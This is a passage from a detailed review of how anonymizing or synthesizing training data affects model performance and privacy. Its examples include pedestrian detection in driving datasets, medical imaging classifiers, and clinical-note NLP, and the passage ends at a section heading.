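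Pose errors probably explain some of the remaining gap between the datasets. ViTPose found joints on 95.8% of the people in Cityscapes but only 85.5% in BDD100K, whose images have a lower resolution. Without joints, the generator has to infer the person's pose from the surroundings.

The researchers also varied how widely the generator sampled its random inputs. Sampling near the centre of the range produces more convincing people, but they look more alike. Person AP on Cityscapes was 18.6 with unrestricted sampling, 19.7 with sampling restricted around one centre, and 20.3 with sampling restricted around many centres, which keeps more variety than using one. More convincing images therefore helped more than the widest variety did, at least on this average measure. Hukkelås and Lindseth warn that a detector trained on similar-looking people may be good at finding only people like them.

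### Cyclists and other road users

Hiding pedestrians can also make detectors worse at finding riders, who weren't hidden. On BDD100K, replacing pedestrians' bodies lowered AP for riders from 9.7 to 5.8, blurring them lowered it to 4.2, and painting them grey lowered it to 3.9. On Cityscapes, the same methods lowered it from 28.8 to 27.9, 25.9 and 25.3, respectively. Scores for cars, trucks and buses barely changed.

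Hukkelås and Lindseth tested whether this drop came from the network learning a distorted representation of pedestrians. They removed the person class from Cityscapes and retrained, so the network no longer had to detect pedestrians. Rider AP still fell, from 25.9 to 24.4 with blurred bodies and 23.7 with grey ones, and bicycle AP fell slightly too. They attribute this to overlap, because erasing the outline of a pedestrian in front of a cyclist also erases part of the cyclist.

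There may be another reason. If every pedestrian in the training images is a grey shape, most of the realistic people left are riders. Without real pedestrians to learn from, a network may label pedestrians on a real street as riders, and these false alarms would lower rider AP. Keeping cyclists intact would help with overlap but not with this confusion. In either case, a team that hides only pedestrians needs to test on cyclists as well.

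### Replaced bodies in a newer detector

Mask R-CNN dates from 2017. *Computer Vision with Anonymized Data* repeats the whole-body experiment with YOLOv10, a much newer detector, in five sizes. The researchers used DeepPrivacy2 to replace people in COCO, then tested each detector on both original and replaced images. AP for the person class was:

| Training images | Test images | Smallest model | Medium model | Largest model |
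|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 39.6 | 49.4 | 51.8 |
| Bodies replaced | Original | 28.7 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| Bodies replaced | Bodies replaced | 40.2 | 47.7 | 49.6 |

The last row shows that protected test images can be misleading. On those images, the smallest model seems to gain slightly from training on artificial people, but when it has to detect real people, its AP is 10.9 points lower than that of the same model trained on original images.

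On real people, the loss shrank as the models grew, from 10.9 points for the smallest to 7.7 for the largest. The study concludes that larger models degrade more, but it bases this on the mean over all of COCO's classes, which fell by 1.7 points for the smallest model and 2.8 for the largest. The person class is the relevant one for a pedestrian detector. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the person loss shrank with each increase in model size, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

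These losses are much smaller than the 31.7 points that Hukkelås and Lindseth measured on the same collection with the same generator. The two studies used different detectors and chose whom to replace in different ways. Hukkelås and Lindseth used human-drawn outlines, while the YOLOv10 study relied on DeepPrivacy2 to find people, and the software missed some who were far away or partly hidden. Those people remained unaltered in the training images and gave the detector good examples, so the smaller losses seem to come partly from incomplete anonymization.

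The technique has long tended to miss distant people. *DeepPrivacy2* (2023) describes an earlier body generator that left many people untouched because its detector often failed on those further from the camera. DeepPrivacy2 combines several detectors, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In a driving dataset, any pedestrians the tool misses are left unprotected, but finding all the distant ones may mean replacing them with badly generated figures.

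The YOLOv10 study also found that replacing people can erase things they wear or carry. A detector trained on original images scored 31.4 AP for neckties on originals, but 1.3 after DeepPrivacy2 had replaced the people wearing them. Replacement also removed the pointed edges of umbrellas. The labels then no longer match the images, as with the artificial faces on workers labelled "goggles". The same could happen to a pedestrian's white cane or crutch, which a car might need to recognize.

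The researchers measured part of this error on 79 frames they had recorded in a care facility. After replacing the people in the frames, they corrected the labels by hand and tested the same detectors against the old and new labels. With the new labels, AP rose or stayed the same for every class, including people. The sample is small and the experiment covers only test labels, but it suggests that some of the apparent loss comes from labels that no longer fit the images. Teams that replace bodies should plan to relabel them.

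The study concludes that DeepPrivacy2 is unsuitable for automated driving because the study's detectors placed boxes imprecisely and DeepPrivacy2 missed distant and partly hidden people. It left street objects such as cars, stop signs and traffic lights unchanged, so using it on a dataset for recognizing signs would be much safer.

### Diffusion models

Most image generators now use diffusion instead of GANs. During training, the developer adds random noise to pictures and teaches a network to remove it. To fill a hole in a photograph, the trained network starts with noise inside the hole and removes it gradually, matching the surroundings at each step.

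*LDFA* (Klemp, Rösch and colleagues, 2023) used this method to replace faces in Cityscapes. The software cuts out each face with a margin of 32 pixels, enlarges the crop to 512 by 512 pixels and runs Stable Diffusion 2, a general-purpose image generator, for 50 steps. It then puts only the new face back into the image. Because the generator can paint things other than faces, it handles false detections well. In one image, the face detector wrongly flagged an indicator light, and the software replaced it with another indicator light. Klemp and colleagues note that a GAN trained on faces would have put a face there.

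They then trained Mask2Former, a network that assigns every pixel to a class, and tested it on original images. Their score, IoU, takes the pixels that both the network and the human labellers mark as a person and divides them by the pixels that either marks. A nearby person fills far more pixels than a distant one and so dominates the result. A second version of the score gives small people more weight to correct for this:

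| Faces in the training images | Person IoU | Person IoU, small people weighted up | Rider IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8 | 66.0 | 62.4 |
| Blurred | 81.3 | 65.3 | 60.9 |
| Covered in white | 81.2 | 63.9 | 60.8 |
| Pixelated | 81.6 | 64.3 | 61.4 |
| Replaced by DeepPrivacy2 | 81.6 | 64.6 | 61.8 |
| Replaced by diffusion | 81.6 | 64.7 | 62.0 |

On the ordinary score, diffusion lost 0.2 points and blur lost 0.5. On the version that gives small people more weight, diffusion lost 1.3 points and blur lost 0.7. Klemp and colleagues report no repeated runs, so both differences between the methods could be due to chance, but the second score gives no reason to prefer artificial faces for distant pedestrians. Diffusion may have done worse on that score because Stable Diffusion often turned very small faces into something resembling a blurry face, and 3,214 of the 3,765 faces in the training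 set were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels.

The older DeepPrivacy, which is not in the table, scored highest for people, at 81.7. But it replaced only 1,878 of the 3,765 faces, so about half the faces in the training images were still real.

Performance dropped more for riders than for pedestrians under every method. Hukkelås and Lindseth saw no change for riders on Cityscapes when they hid only faces, possibly because they had not hidden riders' faces. Klemp and colleagues point out that Cityscapes has about a tenth as many rider pixels as pedestrian pixels, and infer that the choice of anonymization method matters more for rare classes.

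A 2022 study by Zhou and Beyerer found that blurring or cropping faces in Cityscapes slightly reduced segmentation scores for people, according to figures quoted by Klemp and colleagues. Blurring lowered the person score by 0.43% of its value and cropping by 0.99%, while the rider score fell by 0.82% and 2.87%, respectively. These losses are close to those in the Mask2Former test, so the two studies largely agree on the size of the effect. Chen and colleagues summarize the 2022 study as finding that blurring or cropping significantly degraded the segmentation of people, while artificial faces did not.

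A more recent experiment found worse results. *Fast & Efficient Normalizing Flows and Applications of Image Generative Models*, the 2025 thesis that tested face detectors on unaltered images, used a Stable Diffusion-based tool to replace faces in 7,712 training images from EuroCity Persons, a European pedestrian dataset. Recall on real faces fell from 73% to 55% for one YOLOv11 detector and from 60% to 35% for another. The thesis attributes the drop to the poor quality of the generated faces, because many images were dim and the faces hard to make out.

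The thesis's table shows the reverse for a much smaller set of Indian street scenes, with 608 training images. The best detector's recall rose from 81% to 94% after training on artificial faces. But the text says the detector trained on real faces did better, so this result is unreliable. The European figures are for face detection, and pedestrian detection would probably suffer far less. But they show that a generator may work well on clear daytime photographs and badly on dim ones, where good detection matters most.

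Evidence on diffusion-replaced bodies is thinner. Malm, Rönnbäck and colleagues replaced whole bodies using Stable Diffusion and report a minimal drop on a segmentation task, with faces anonymized in 95.5% of cases. Zwick (2024), in *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization*, reports better image quality than earlier tools. *Evaluating the Impact of Face Anonymization Methods on Computer Vision* found that diffusion disturbed existing models less than other methods did, but the study did not retrain those models. These results suggest that diffusion could narrow the gap, so the poor scores for GAN-made bodies should not be treated as a permanent limit. Testing this would require training a pedestrian detector on a street dataset with diffusion-made bodies and evaluating it on real people.

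### What average precision leaves out

The scores above give little information about how well detectors find unusual pedestrians, who often matter most for safety. Klemp and colleagues found only 8 faces of at least 96 by 96 pixels in the Cityscapes training set, which they attribute to test drivers keeping a safe distance from pedestrians. The finding that hiding faces barely affects detection therefore applies mainly to distant pedestrians. It may not hold for a car creeping through a crowd or a delivery robot on a pavement.

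Results on COCO give some idea of what might change at close range. Blurring faces lowered box AP by 0.7 points for the smallest people, 10.6 for medium-sized ones and 5.2 for the largest. Replacing faces instead cut these losses to 0.5, 2.9 and 0.3. If street cameras filmed people at such sizes, replacement would be clearly better than blurring.

A car at 130 km/h covers 100 metres in less than three seconds, so it has to detect pedestrians while they are still tiny in the image. Hiding faces seems harmless at this distance. In the Zenseact test, AP for the smallest objects was 7.3 whether the detector was trained on original or blurred images, although it detected them poorly in both cases. Replacing bodies is more worrying, because generators draw small figures badly.

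Detecting partly hidden pedestrians may depend more on their faces. If a child is behind a parked car with only the head showing, blurring the face removes much of what a detector could use. None of the experiments above includes a separate score for such cases. Zenseact's labels record how much of each pedestrian is hidden, so the company could calculate that score with the detectors it has already trained.

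A car also has to predict what a pedestrian will do. Someone looking at the car is less likely to step out than someone looking at a phone, but a detector only has to draw a box around each of them. Anonymization could therefore remove all the information a model needs to tell these two people apart without lowering the detector's AP.

The closest measure of gaze recognition in the training experiments is the COCO score for locating joints and facial points, since the eyes, ears and nose show which way a head is turned. For people who fill a large part of the picture, the score fell from 73.0 to 63.5 with blurred faces and to 69.9 with replaced faces. For medium-sized people, it fell from 61.2 to 48.6 with blurring and to 56.1 with replacement. The score covers the whole body, so it does not show how much of the loss came from the face. Head direction is also only a rough guide to gaze, because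 people can move their eyes without turning their heads.

Medical video offers closer evidence on gaze. In *Practical Digital Disguises*, Wilson, Shic and colleagues (2022) studied 22 recordings of autism assessments, in which a child's gaze and expression are essential to the diagnosis. They argue that blur strong enough to protect identity destroys essentially all of this information, while blur weak enough to leave gaze visible fails to protect the child. They also judge that networks that generate a new face preserve gaze only loosely. They chose face swapping instead, which puts another person's likeness on the child's face and is meant to keep its movements.

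Face swapping depends on finding the face in every frame. In four of the recordings, automatic detection found the child's face in 54%, 57%, 73% and 95% of the frames where it was present, and a person had to mark many of the missed frames by hand. Street footage would pose the same difficulty because faces are small, moving and low-resolution, and it would contain far more people. If the software missed a pedestrian's face in some frames, the footage would alternate between the real face and an artificial one. A model that learns from sequences could mistake those changes for a turn of the head.

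Alibeigi and colleagues say that their commercial replacement preserves pedestrians' line of sight and could support research on predicting people's intentions. They measured neither claim, and they list the effect on tasks other than object detection in single images as unexplored. Hukkelås and Lindseth name two further obstacles: keeping an artificial person consistent from one frame to the next, and across several cameras. Without consistency across cameras, a car's training images might show the same pedestrian looking towards the road from the left camera and away from it from the right.

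## Can wholly synthetic data replace data about real people?

An artificial pedestrian pasted into a street photograph still has the position and pose of the real person it replaced. Wholly synthetic data remove this link. Images rendered from a virtual world, as in a video game, carry little privacy risk because the people in them are usually 3D characters made by a designer. Records sampled from a generative model are riskier because the model is trained on data about real patients or passers-by and may reproduce some of it.

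Developers can use synthetic data to replace real records or to add to them. Replacing them keeps real people's records out of the final model's training set. Adding synthetic data may make the model more accurate, but it doesn't protect the people in the real records, which all stay in the training set. Many of the most encouraging results for synthetic data come from adding it to real records.

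### Pedestrians from a game engine

*MOTSynth* (2021) tested whether synthetic data could replace real data for pedestrian detection. The researchers filmed crowds in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, by day and night and in nine kinds of weather. They varied the clothes, hair and bags of the game's 579 characters to create 9,519 different pedestrians. The dataset has 1.3 million frames with 40 million labelled pedestrian instances. The game engine supplied each character's position, so no one had to label the frames by hand.

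They trained Faster R-CNN on these frames and tested it on MOT17 and MOT20, two sets of real videos of busy public places. On MOT17 it scored 79.0 AP, against 76.7 for the same detector trained on COCO's real photographs. On MOT20, where the crowds are much denser, it scored 53.9 against 43.7. Both detectors were pretrained on ImageNet, so the one trained on synthetic frames had also learned from real photographs.

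COCO is a weak opponent here, because it contains everyday photographs and few crowds. A harder comparison is with real footage of the same kind. The researchers took the detector trained on game footage, trained it further on real frames from each video collection, and ran both versions on the collections' official test videos:

| Test videos | Training data | AP | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|---|
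| MOT17 | Game footage only | 80 | 16,400 of 114,564 (14%) |
| MOT17 | Game footage, then real | 80 | 12,223 of 114,564 (11%) |
| MOT20 | Game footage only | 62 | 136,622 of 343,524 (40%) |
| MOT20 | Game footage, then real | 72 | 102,468 of 343,524 (30%) |

On MOT17 the real frames left AP unchanged but cut the number of missed pedestrians by a quarter and slightly reduced false alarms. AP summarizes performance over all confidence levels, but a working detector uses one cut-off, and at this cut-off the real frames clearly helped. On MOT20 they improved both measures. The researchers think this is because their game scenes contained no extremely dense crowds.

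Gaps in simulated data can be more extreme. *RealDriveSim* (Jadon, Wang et al., 2025) compared four rendered driving datasets by training Faster R-CNN on each and testing it on Cityscapes. Detectors trained on two of the older datasets, SHIFT and VIPER, scored 0.0 AP on riders, probably because those datasets have no separate label for riders. Detectors trained on the other two scored 59.3 and 67.4. Unlike footage from a real street, a simulator includes only the kinds of road user that its developers thought to add.

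The variety of synthetic data matters more than its volume. *MOTSynth* reused the scripted scenes of an older game dataset and changed only how varied the pedestrians looked, which raised Faster R-CNN's AP on MOT17 from 69.7 to 78.6.

Jadon and colleagues used a newer simulator, with more realistic images, and still found a gap. Their own dataset gave a person AP50 of 56.4 on Cityscapes, which rose to 68.4 after further training on Cityscapes' real images. On BDD100K it rose from 27.8 to 36.8. They didn't train this detector on real images alone, but they did make the full comparison for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They trained a network to label each point in a scan and tested it on real scans from SemanticKITTI, a German driving dataset. The scores are IoU:

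| Training data | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans | 63.4 | 77.3 |
| Synthetic scans | 20.3 | 38.5 |
| Both | 69.6 | 84.2 |

Replacing the real scans with synthetic ones cut the network's pedestrian score by two-thirds, while adding synthetic scans to the real ones raised it by six points. *How much real data do we actually need* (2019) reports a similar result from an older experiment with cameras. A detector trained on synthetic images plus 10% of the real ones was better at detecting people than one trained on all the real images.

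Adding synthetic data to real data doesn't always help, though. *BodyBridge* (2026) added about 900 frames to a real driving dataset, in which a generative model had made simulated pedestrians look more realistic. The study tried nine versions of these frames, with the same scenes and labels, and trained a YOLO11 detector six times with each. The version with the most accurate body poses made almost no difference, and less accurate ones lowered AP50 by 1.0 to 3.9 points.

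The choice of test data can hide such losses. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) tested detectors trained on different mixtures of simulated and real recordings from a camera that registers changes in brightness. When almost half of the validation recordings were simulated, detectors trained on a balanced mixture did best. On fully real recordings, scores rose steadily with the share of real training data.

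### Why generators lose rare cases

No commercial game engine can render a convincing tumour, so developers of medical models usually sample from a generative model fitted to real patients. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 chest X-rays, of which 20 show a rare tumour. It trains a generator on them and gives the output to an outside company. The tumour can disappear or change at several points:

1. Training adjusts the generator to reduce its average error over all the images. The tumour images contribute 0.02% of that average, so the generator can draw them badly at almost no cost.
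2. Twenty patients show only some of the shapes and positions the tumour can take. If most of them happen to be elderly men, the generator may learn that the tumour comes with an elderly man's chest.
3. The generator may be too simple for some patients. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, point out that if the records of one group follow more complicated patterns than the generator can represent, the errors fall on that group.
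4. Sampling involves chance. If 2 in 10,000 patients have a condition, even a perfect generator has about a 14% chance of leaving it out of a synthetic set of 10,000 records.
5. Developers usually discard images that fail a quality check, and unusual images are more likely to fail.

The hospital can avoid the fourth problem by generating more tumour images, but these will not contain shapes that the generator never learned. *CytoDiff* (2025) took this approach with blood cells, training classifiers on 3,000 synthetic images per class when some classes had as few as 16 real ones. Classifiers trained only on synthetic images scored best, but the test set also included synthetic images because there were too few real cells for a reliable test. The researchers acknowledge that this favours classifiers trained on synthetic images.

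If the generator draws all 20 tumours faithfully, it can expose patients. For a common disease, it can combine features of thousands of patients, so no image need resemble any one of them. With 20 patients, it has much less to combine. If only one of them has both the tumour and an unusual spinal implant, a faithful image of that combination is a picture of that patient. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (Thalhammer, Ogórek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which diffusion models trained on heart and knee scans reproduced some of their training scans. The same group later found that larger training sets reduce the problem, but a rare disease provides few scans to train on. The hospital therefore has to choose between images that distort its rarest patients and images that expose them.

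### Replacing real scans

Thalhammer and colleagues tried to limit this leakage. They wanted to train a classifier to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in single slices of chest CT scans. Their generator compresses each slice into a list of 512 numbers and can produce a slice from any list of that length. They compressed the slices of 871 patients and sampled new lists close to the real ones, separately for slices with and without a clot. They discarded any new list that was closer to a real one than a cut-off distance, set so that only 5% of real slices have another real slice within that distance.

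They then trained a ResNet-50 classifier ten times on 38,000 real slices, ten times on 38,000 synthetic ones and ten times on 19,000 of each. The test used 4,000 real slices, 1,000 of them with a clot. They repeated the whole procedure on RadFusion, a dataset from Stanford, but kept the generator they had trained on the original dataset, RSNA:

| Test data | Training slices | AUROC | Clots missed | False alarms |
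|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA | Real | 87.2 | 5.5% | 34.0% |
| RSNA | Synthetic | 86.2 | 9.9% | 30.9% |
| RSNA | Half of each | 86.5 | 8.0% | 30.8% |
| RadFusion | Real | 92.8 | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| RadFusion | Synthetic | 87.2 | 12.5% | 27.1% |
| RadFusion | Half of each | 91.6 | 10.9% | 21.4% |

On RSNA, the AUROC fell by only one point, but the share of missed clots nearly doubled. This is partly because the researchers chose a cut-off separately for each classifier, and the one trained on synthetic data got a stricter cut-off, which also led to fewer false alarms. A hospital could loosen the cut-off to catch more clots, but it would need data from real patients to notice the problem.

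The loss on RadFusion is larger and harder to remove by adjustment. The generator had never trained on Stanford's scans, and the classifier raised false alarms on 27% of healthy slices instead of 17%. Mixtures of real and synthetic slices did worse than real data on both datasets. However, they were the same size as the real set and had only half as many real slices, so this result isn't evidence against adding synthetic slices to the full real set.

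Thalhammer and colleagues compared all 38,000 synthetic RSNA slices with the real ones and found no copies. They call their method "privacy-aware" because the filter gives no formal guarantee. They also tested a simpler generator, a diffusion model trained directly on the labelled slices. Classifiers trained on its output reached an AUROC of 77.7, so the loss from using synthetic data on this task was one point or nearly ten, depending on the generator.

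A larger experiment gave the synthetic data the advantage of numbers. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion to about 68,000 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, together with the radiologists' summaries and each patient's age, sex and race. They then generated 565,154 X-rays and trained classifiers to recognize 13 kinds of finding. The table gives AUROC on real X-rays from the same hospital and from three other collections:

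| Training data | Boston | CheXpert (California) | PadChest (Spain) | VinDr (Vietnam) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66,000 real | 77.2 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 64.1 |
| 565,000 synthetic | 75.6 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 63.5 |
| Both, mixed | 77.0 | 73.0 | 75.3 | 64.1 |
| Synthetic first, then real | 79.8 | 73.2 | 78.1 | 68.3 |

At the original hospital, a classifier trained only on synthetic X-rays scored 1.6 points lower than one trained on real X-rays, but it scored 3.2 points higher in Spain. In Vietnam, their scores did not differ significantly. The first classifier needed at least about 300,000 synthetic images, more than four times the number of real ones, to match the second on the outside collections.

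Results from other generators are similar. In *CheXGenBench* (2025), a classifier trained on 20,000 synthetic X-rays from the best generator tested matched or outperformed one trained on real X-rays for 10 of 13 findings. This suggests that synthetic chest X-rays can now replace real ones for common findings with little loss in performance. None of these experiments includes a separate result for a disease with only a few dozen real cases, where the loss is likely to be greatest.

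### Adding synthetic patients

In the Boston experiment, the classifier pretrained on synthetic X-rays and then adapted to real ones performed best on every test set. It needed fewer than 10,000 real images to match the classifier trained on all 66,000. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) reports a larger reduction in the real data needed. After synthetic pretraining, a classifier adapted on 1% of the real images reached an AUROC of 78.6, against 78.1 for a classifier trained on all of them.

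These savings in real data protect privacy less than they appear to. The Boston generator had learned from almost all the real images that the classifier was supposed to do without, and the other team generated its synthetic X-rays from real patients' reports and used those patients' disease labels, so somebody still had to collect and hold the original records. A general-purpose image generator would avoid this, because a hospital need not train it on its own patients. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) tested such images for training pneumonia classifiers. On one set of real X-rays, the resulting classifier did about as well as one trained on images from the Boston generator, but on another it did worse.

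The case for adding synthetic data to real data is stronger when a group is missing from the real data. The Boston dataset had 45,102 X-rays of white patients and 2,452 of Asian patients. Moroianu and colleagues generated about 155,700 synthetic X-rays each for white, Black and Hispanic patients and 97,903 for Asian patients. The Asian total is lower because the researchers discarded any image whose apparent race, sex or age did not match the request, and nearly all the mismatches were in race. They attribute this partly to the generator having learned from few real Asian patients.

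Pretraining on these images and then adapting to real ones improved AUROC for all eight combinations of sex and race on CheXpert, and for seven of eight at the Boston hospital, where AUROC for Asian women did not change significantly. In Boston, the gap in underdiagnosis (how often the classifier declared a sick patient healthy) between the best-served and worst-served combinations of sex and race shrank from 26.0 to 21.0 percentage points. In Spain, however, the gap in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served combinations of sex and age grew from 29.5 to 31.5 points.

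Rendering can help in the same way. Software that locates people's joints has trouble with wheelchair users. *WheelPose* (2024) shows a standard network placing a person's shins on their hand and missing a wheelchair dancer. The researchers rendered wheelchair users for training and report better pose estimates for real ones. Since the rendered people are not copies of anyone, this adds examples of a small group without filming its members.

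But adding synthetic data to real data can harm the privacy of the people already in the dataset. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *When T2I Synthetic Data Backfires*, trained image classifiers on real images alone and on a mixture with four synthetic images for every real one. They then ran membership inference attacks, allowing the attacker to wrongly flag only one in 1,000 images from outside the training set. On a 100-category version of ImageNet, the attacker identified 12% of the real training images when the classifier was trained on real images alone and 21.2% when it was trained on the mixture.

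They attribute this to slight but consistent differences between synthetic and real images, which people cannot always see. Once synthetic images make up most of the training set, the real ones become unusual, and a network tends to memorize unusual cases because the common pattern does not fit them. Li and colleagues tested photographs, faces and satellite images but not medical scans. A hospital that adds synthetic patients should still test for this effect before it releases the classifier.

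### Rewritten clinical notes

With text, the question is whether a synthetic note protects a patient better than a real note with names and dates removed. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not always enough*, compared the two using discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records whose curators had already removed identifying details. The task was to assign each summary diagnosis and procedure codes from the 50 most frequent.

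To make the synthetic notes, the researchers used software to extract the key phrases from each real note and list them in their original order. They then asked the language model GPT-3.5 to write a 2,250-word description of a patient containing those phrases. They trained one classifier on 4,033 real notes and others on rewritten versions, and tested all of them on real notes.

For privacy, they simulated an attacker who has obtained a patient's real note and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The attacker feeds the note to the classifier and looks at how confident the predictions are, because a classifier tends to be surer about notes it has learned from. The attacker's advantage is the share of training notes correctly identified minus the share of other notes wrongly identified, so 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of assigned codes that were right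 with the share of true codes found:

| Training notes | F1 | True codes missed | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, de-identified | 0.69 | 35% | 0.37 |
| Rewritten from 1,000 phrases | 0.67–0.68 | 36–38% | 0.35 |
| Rewritten from 250 phrases | 0.66 | 38–41% | 0.32–0.34 |

The ranges cover two versions of GPT-3.5. Rewriting the notes lowered F1 by one to three points and added very little privacy. This is not surprising, since each synthetic note paraphrases one patient's note and keeps most of its medical content. Cutting the number of phrases from 1,000 to 250 lowered the attacker's advantage by at most 0.03, and more codes went missing.

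The experiment supports only limited conclusions because it assumed close to the worst case for the attack and used an old model, GPT-3.5. The attacker trained on the same classifier that was under attack and already had the patient's note. A newer model might paraphrase better, but better paraphrases would also keep more of the patient's details. A generator that learned from many notes and wrote about invented patients might protect people better than a paraphrase, but it would again have difficulty with rare diseases. The task included only frequent codes, so the loss for a rare diagnosis is unknown.

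The real notes were not a safe alternative. When the researchers trained the classifier for longer on all 8,066 de-identified notes, F1 rose to 0.71 and the attacker's advantage rose to 0.47. Removing names does not stop this attack, because the attack relies on the rest of the note.

### Generators with a privacy guarantee

Filters and copy searches catch only the leaks that someone thought to look for. A developer who wants a guarantee can train the generator with differential privacy. The same guarantee then covers any amount of data sampled from the generator and every model trained on those data.

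In the simplest designs, the privacy guarantee distorts data about rare groups the most. Many generators for tables of records count how many people have each combination of attributes, add random noise to the counts and sample from the result. With a privacy budget of ε = 0.1, the usual noise shifts a single count by about 10 people on average. That is an error of 0.5% in a group of 2,000 but 50% in a group of 20.

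*Can You Fake It Until You Make It?* (Cheng, Suriyakumar et al., 2021) examined whether classifiers trained on differentially private synthetic data treat groups fairly. According to *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models* (2021), the study showed that using such data in image tasks can widen accuracy gaps between subgroups. The later paper objects that the groups that did badly in those tasks were mostly rare ones, so the gap largely reflects the shortage of examples. The result does not settle what happens to a group that is large but already disadvantaged in the data.

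Later tests used tables rather than images. *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) trained classifiers on the output of four private generators at a range of privacy budgets, and three of the four frequently made the classifiers less fair. In *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022) trained ten generators for each method and budget and sampled ten datasets from each to reduce the effect of chance. Some generators shrank the small groups further (the Matthew effect), while others enlarged them at the expense of the majority (the Robin Hood effect). In both cases, accuracy fell most for small groups. A developer therefore cannot measure this loss by counting the minority records in the synthetic dataset.

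Andrey and colleagues propose fitting a separate generator to each group. This uses hardly any extra privacy budget, because each person's record goes into only one generator, and it stops the majority's patterns from overwriting those of a smaller group. However, each generator has fewer records to learn from, and the noise is larger relative to a small group. They expect the method to help when groups have different patterns and to do harm when the main problem is a group's small size.

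For images, the noise also lowers quality. Thalhammer and colleagues point out that private training would have protected only the patients whose scans trained their generator, not the patients they were concerned about, whose compressed scans it used to make new slices. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared synthetic images with private training on real ones for faces, skin disease and chest X-rays. Classifiers trained on images from good diffusion models sometimes balanced accuracy and privacy better than classifiers trained on the real images with DP-SGD, and sometimes did better for underrepresented groups. The comparison measured privacy by how well membership inference attacks worked, so an ordinary diffusion model could score better without any guarantee against a stronger attack.

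## What does a text model lose when names, dates and places are changed?

A hospital that wants to share clinical notes can keep the real notes and change only the details that identify people. This alters the text far less than generating new notes does, but a model may need some of the details that disappear. Here is an invented sentence in its original form and after three kinds of change:

| Version | Text |
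|---|---|
| Original | Anna Reyes started warfarin at Hillside Clinic in Leeds on 2 May 2024, and on 9 May her husband Tom found Anna bruised and confused. |
| Masked | [NAME] started warfarin at [CLINIC] in [PLACE] on [DATE], and on [DATE] her husband [NAME] found [NAME] bruised and confused. |
| Pseudonymized | Maria Costa started warfarin at Northgate Clinic in York on 2 May 2024, and on 9 May her husband Paul found Maria bruised and confused. |
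| Dates shifted | Anna Reyes started warfarin at Hillside Clinic in Leeds on 25 January 2024, and on 1 February her husband Tom found Anna bruised and confused. |

Warfarin thins the blood and can cause bleeding, so it matters that the bruises appeared within a week. Masking removes that interval, and the masked sentence doesn't show that the first and last [NAME] are the same person. Pseudonymization keeps both facts but changes the clinic and town. If Hillside had been handing out tablets of the wrong strength, a model could no longer link the affected patients to the clinic.

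Shifting the dates keeps the interval and the clinic, but Anna's bleeding no longer falls in the same week as other Hillside patients' bleeding. Date shifting alone would also leave Anna's name in the text, so a hospital would combine it with one of the other two methods.

### Small losses on most clinical tasks

Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller (2022), in *Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?*, altered clinical training notes in seven ways. They trained versions of BERT, a language model that reads and classifies text, on each altered set and tested them on unaltered notes. They trained each model five times, or 25 times when the alteration itself involved chance. The table shows four of the seven alterations and the change in score, in percent, compared with training on unaltered notes:

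| Task | Identifiers replaced by XXXX | All numbers masked | All content words replaced by synonyms | Four notes merged into one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking status | +1.4 | +0.3 | −8.3 | −7.3 |
| Obesity and related diseases | +0.8 | −0.6 | −9.0 | −37.0 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | +1.6 | +0.1 | −8.4 | −14.8 |
| How similar are two sentences? | −1.2 | −0.1 | −22.0 | −24.3 |
| Finding medical terms | −0.3 | −0.5 | −15.8 | not tested |
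| Finding drugs, doses and side effects | −0.8 | −5.1 | −9.7 | not tested |

Replacing identifiers made little difference to performance, and the only statistically significant change it caused was a gain. Masking numbers, however, lowered performance on the drug task by 5.1%, because the model had to find doses and strengths, which are mostly numbers. Software that checks prescriptions would need that information. A crude filter that removes dates and phone numbers by deleting every string of digits could cause the same damage.

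*Clinical Text Anonymization, its Influence on Downstream NLP Tasks* (2023), the later version of the study, reports that the notes already contained artificial names and dates before the experiment began. The first column compares these artificial identifiers with XXXX, so it can't show what a model loses when real ones are removed.

The weak methods also gave weak protection. Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues simulated an attacker who has one original note and searches 3,500 altered notes for the one that shares the most words with it. The attacker found the right note every time unless the researchers merged notes. Merging four notes cut the success rate to 28% but caused the largest losses on the obesity task.

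In *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models*, Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024) compared two BERT models, one further pretrained on unaltered notes from the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm and the other on a pseudonymized copy. They fine-tuned both on five clinical tasks, using original and pseudonymized data, and trained 300 models in all. No model trained entirely on unaltered notes did significantly better than one trained on pseudonymized data at both stages. On finding clinical terms, for example, the F1 score was 0.851 without pseudonymization and 0.853 to 0.856 with it.

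However, they tested each model on the kind of text it had been adapted on, so the models adapted on pseudonymized text were never tested on real names. Their results apply to a hospital that also pseudonymizes each new note before the model processes it. Vakili and colleagues describe two earlier studies that trained models to find identifying details in pseudonymized notes and tested them on real ones. In one, F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.728. In the other, recall fell from 85% to 50%, mostly because the model missed places, care units and full dates. Real notes probably refer to these in more ways than the lists of substitutes include.

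### Tags or realistic substitutes

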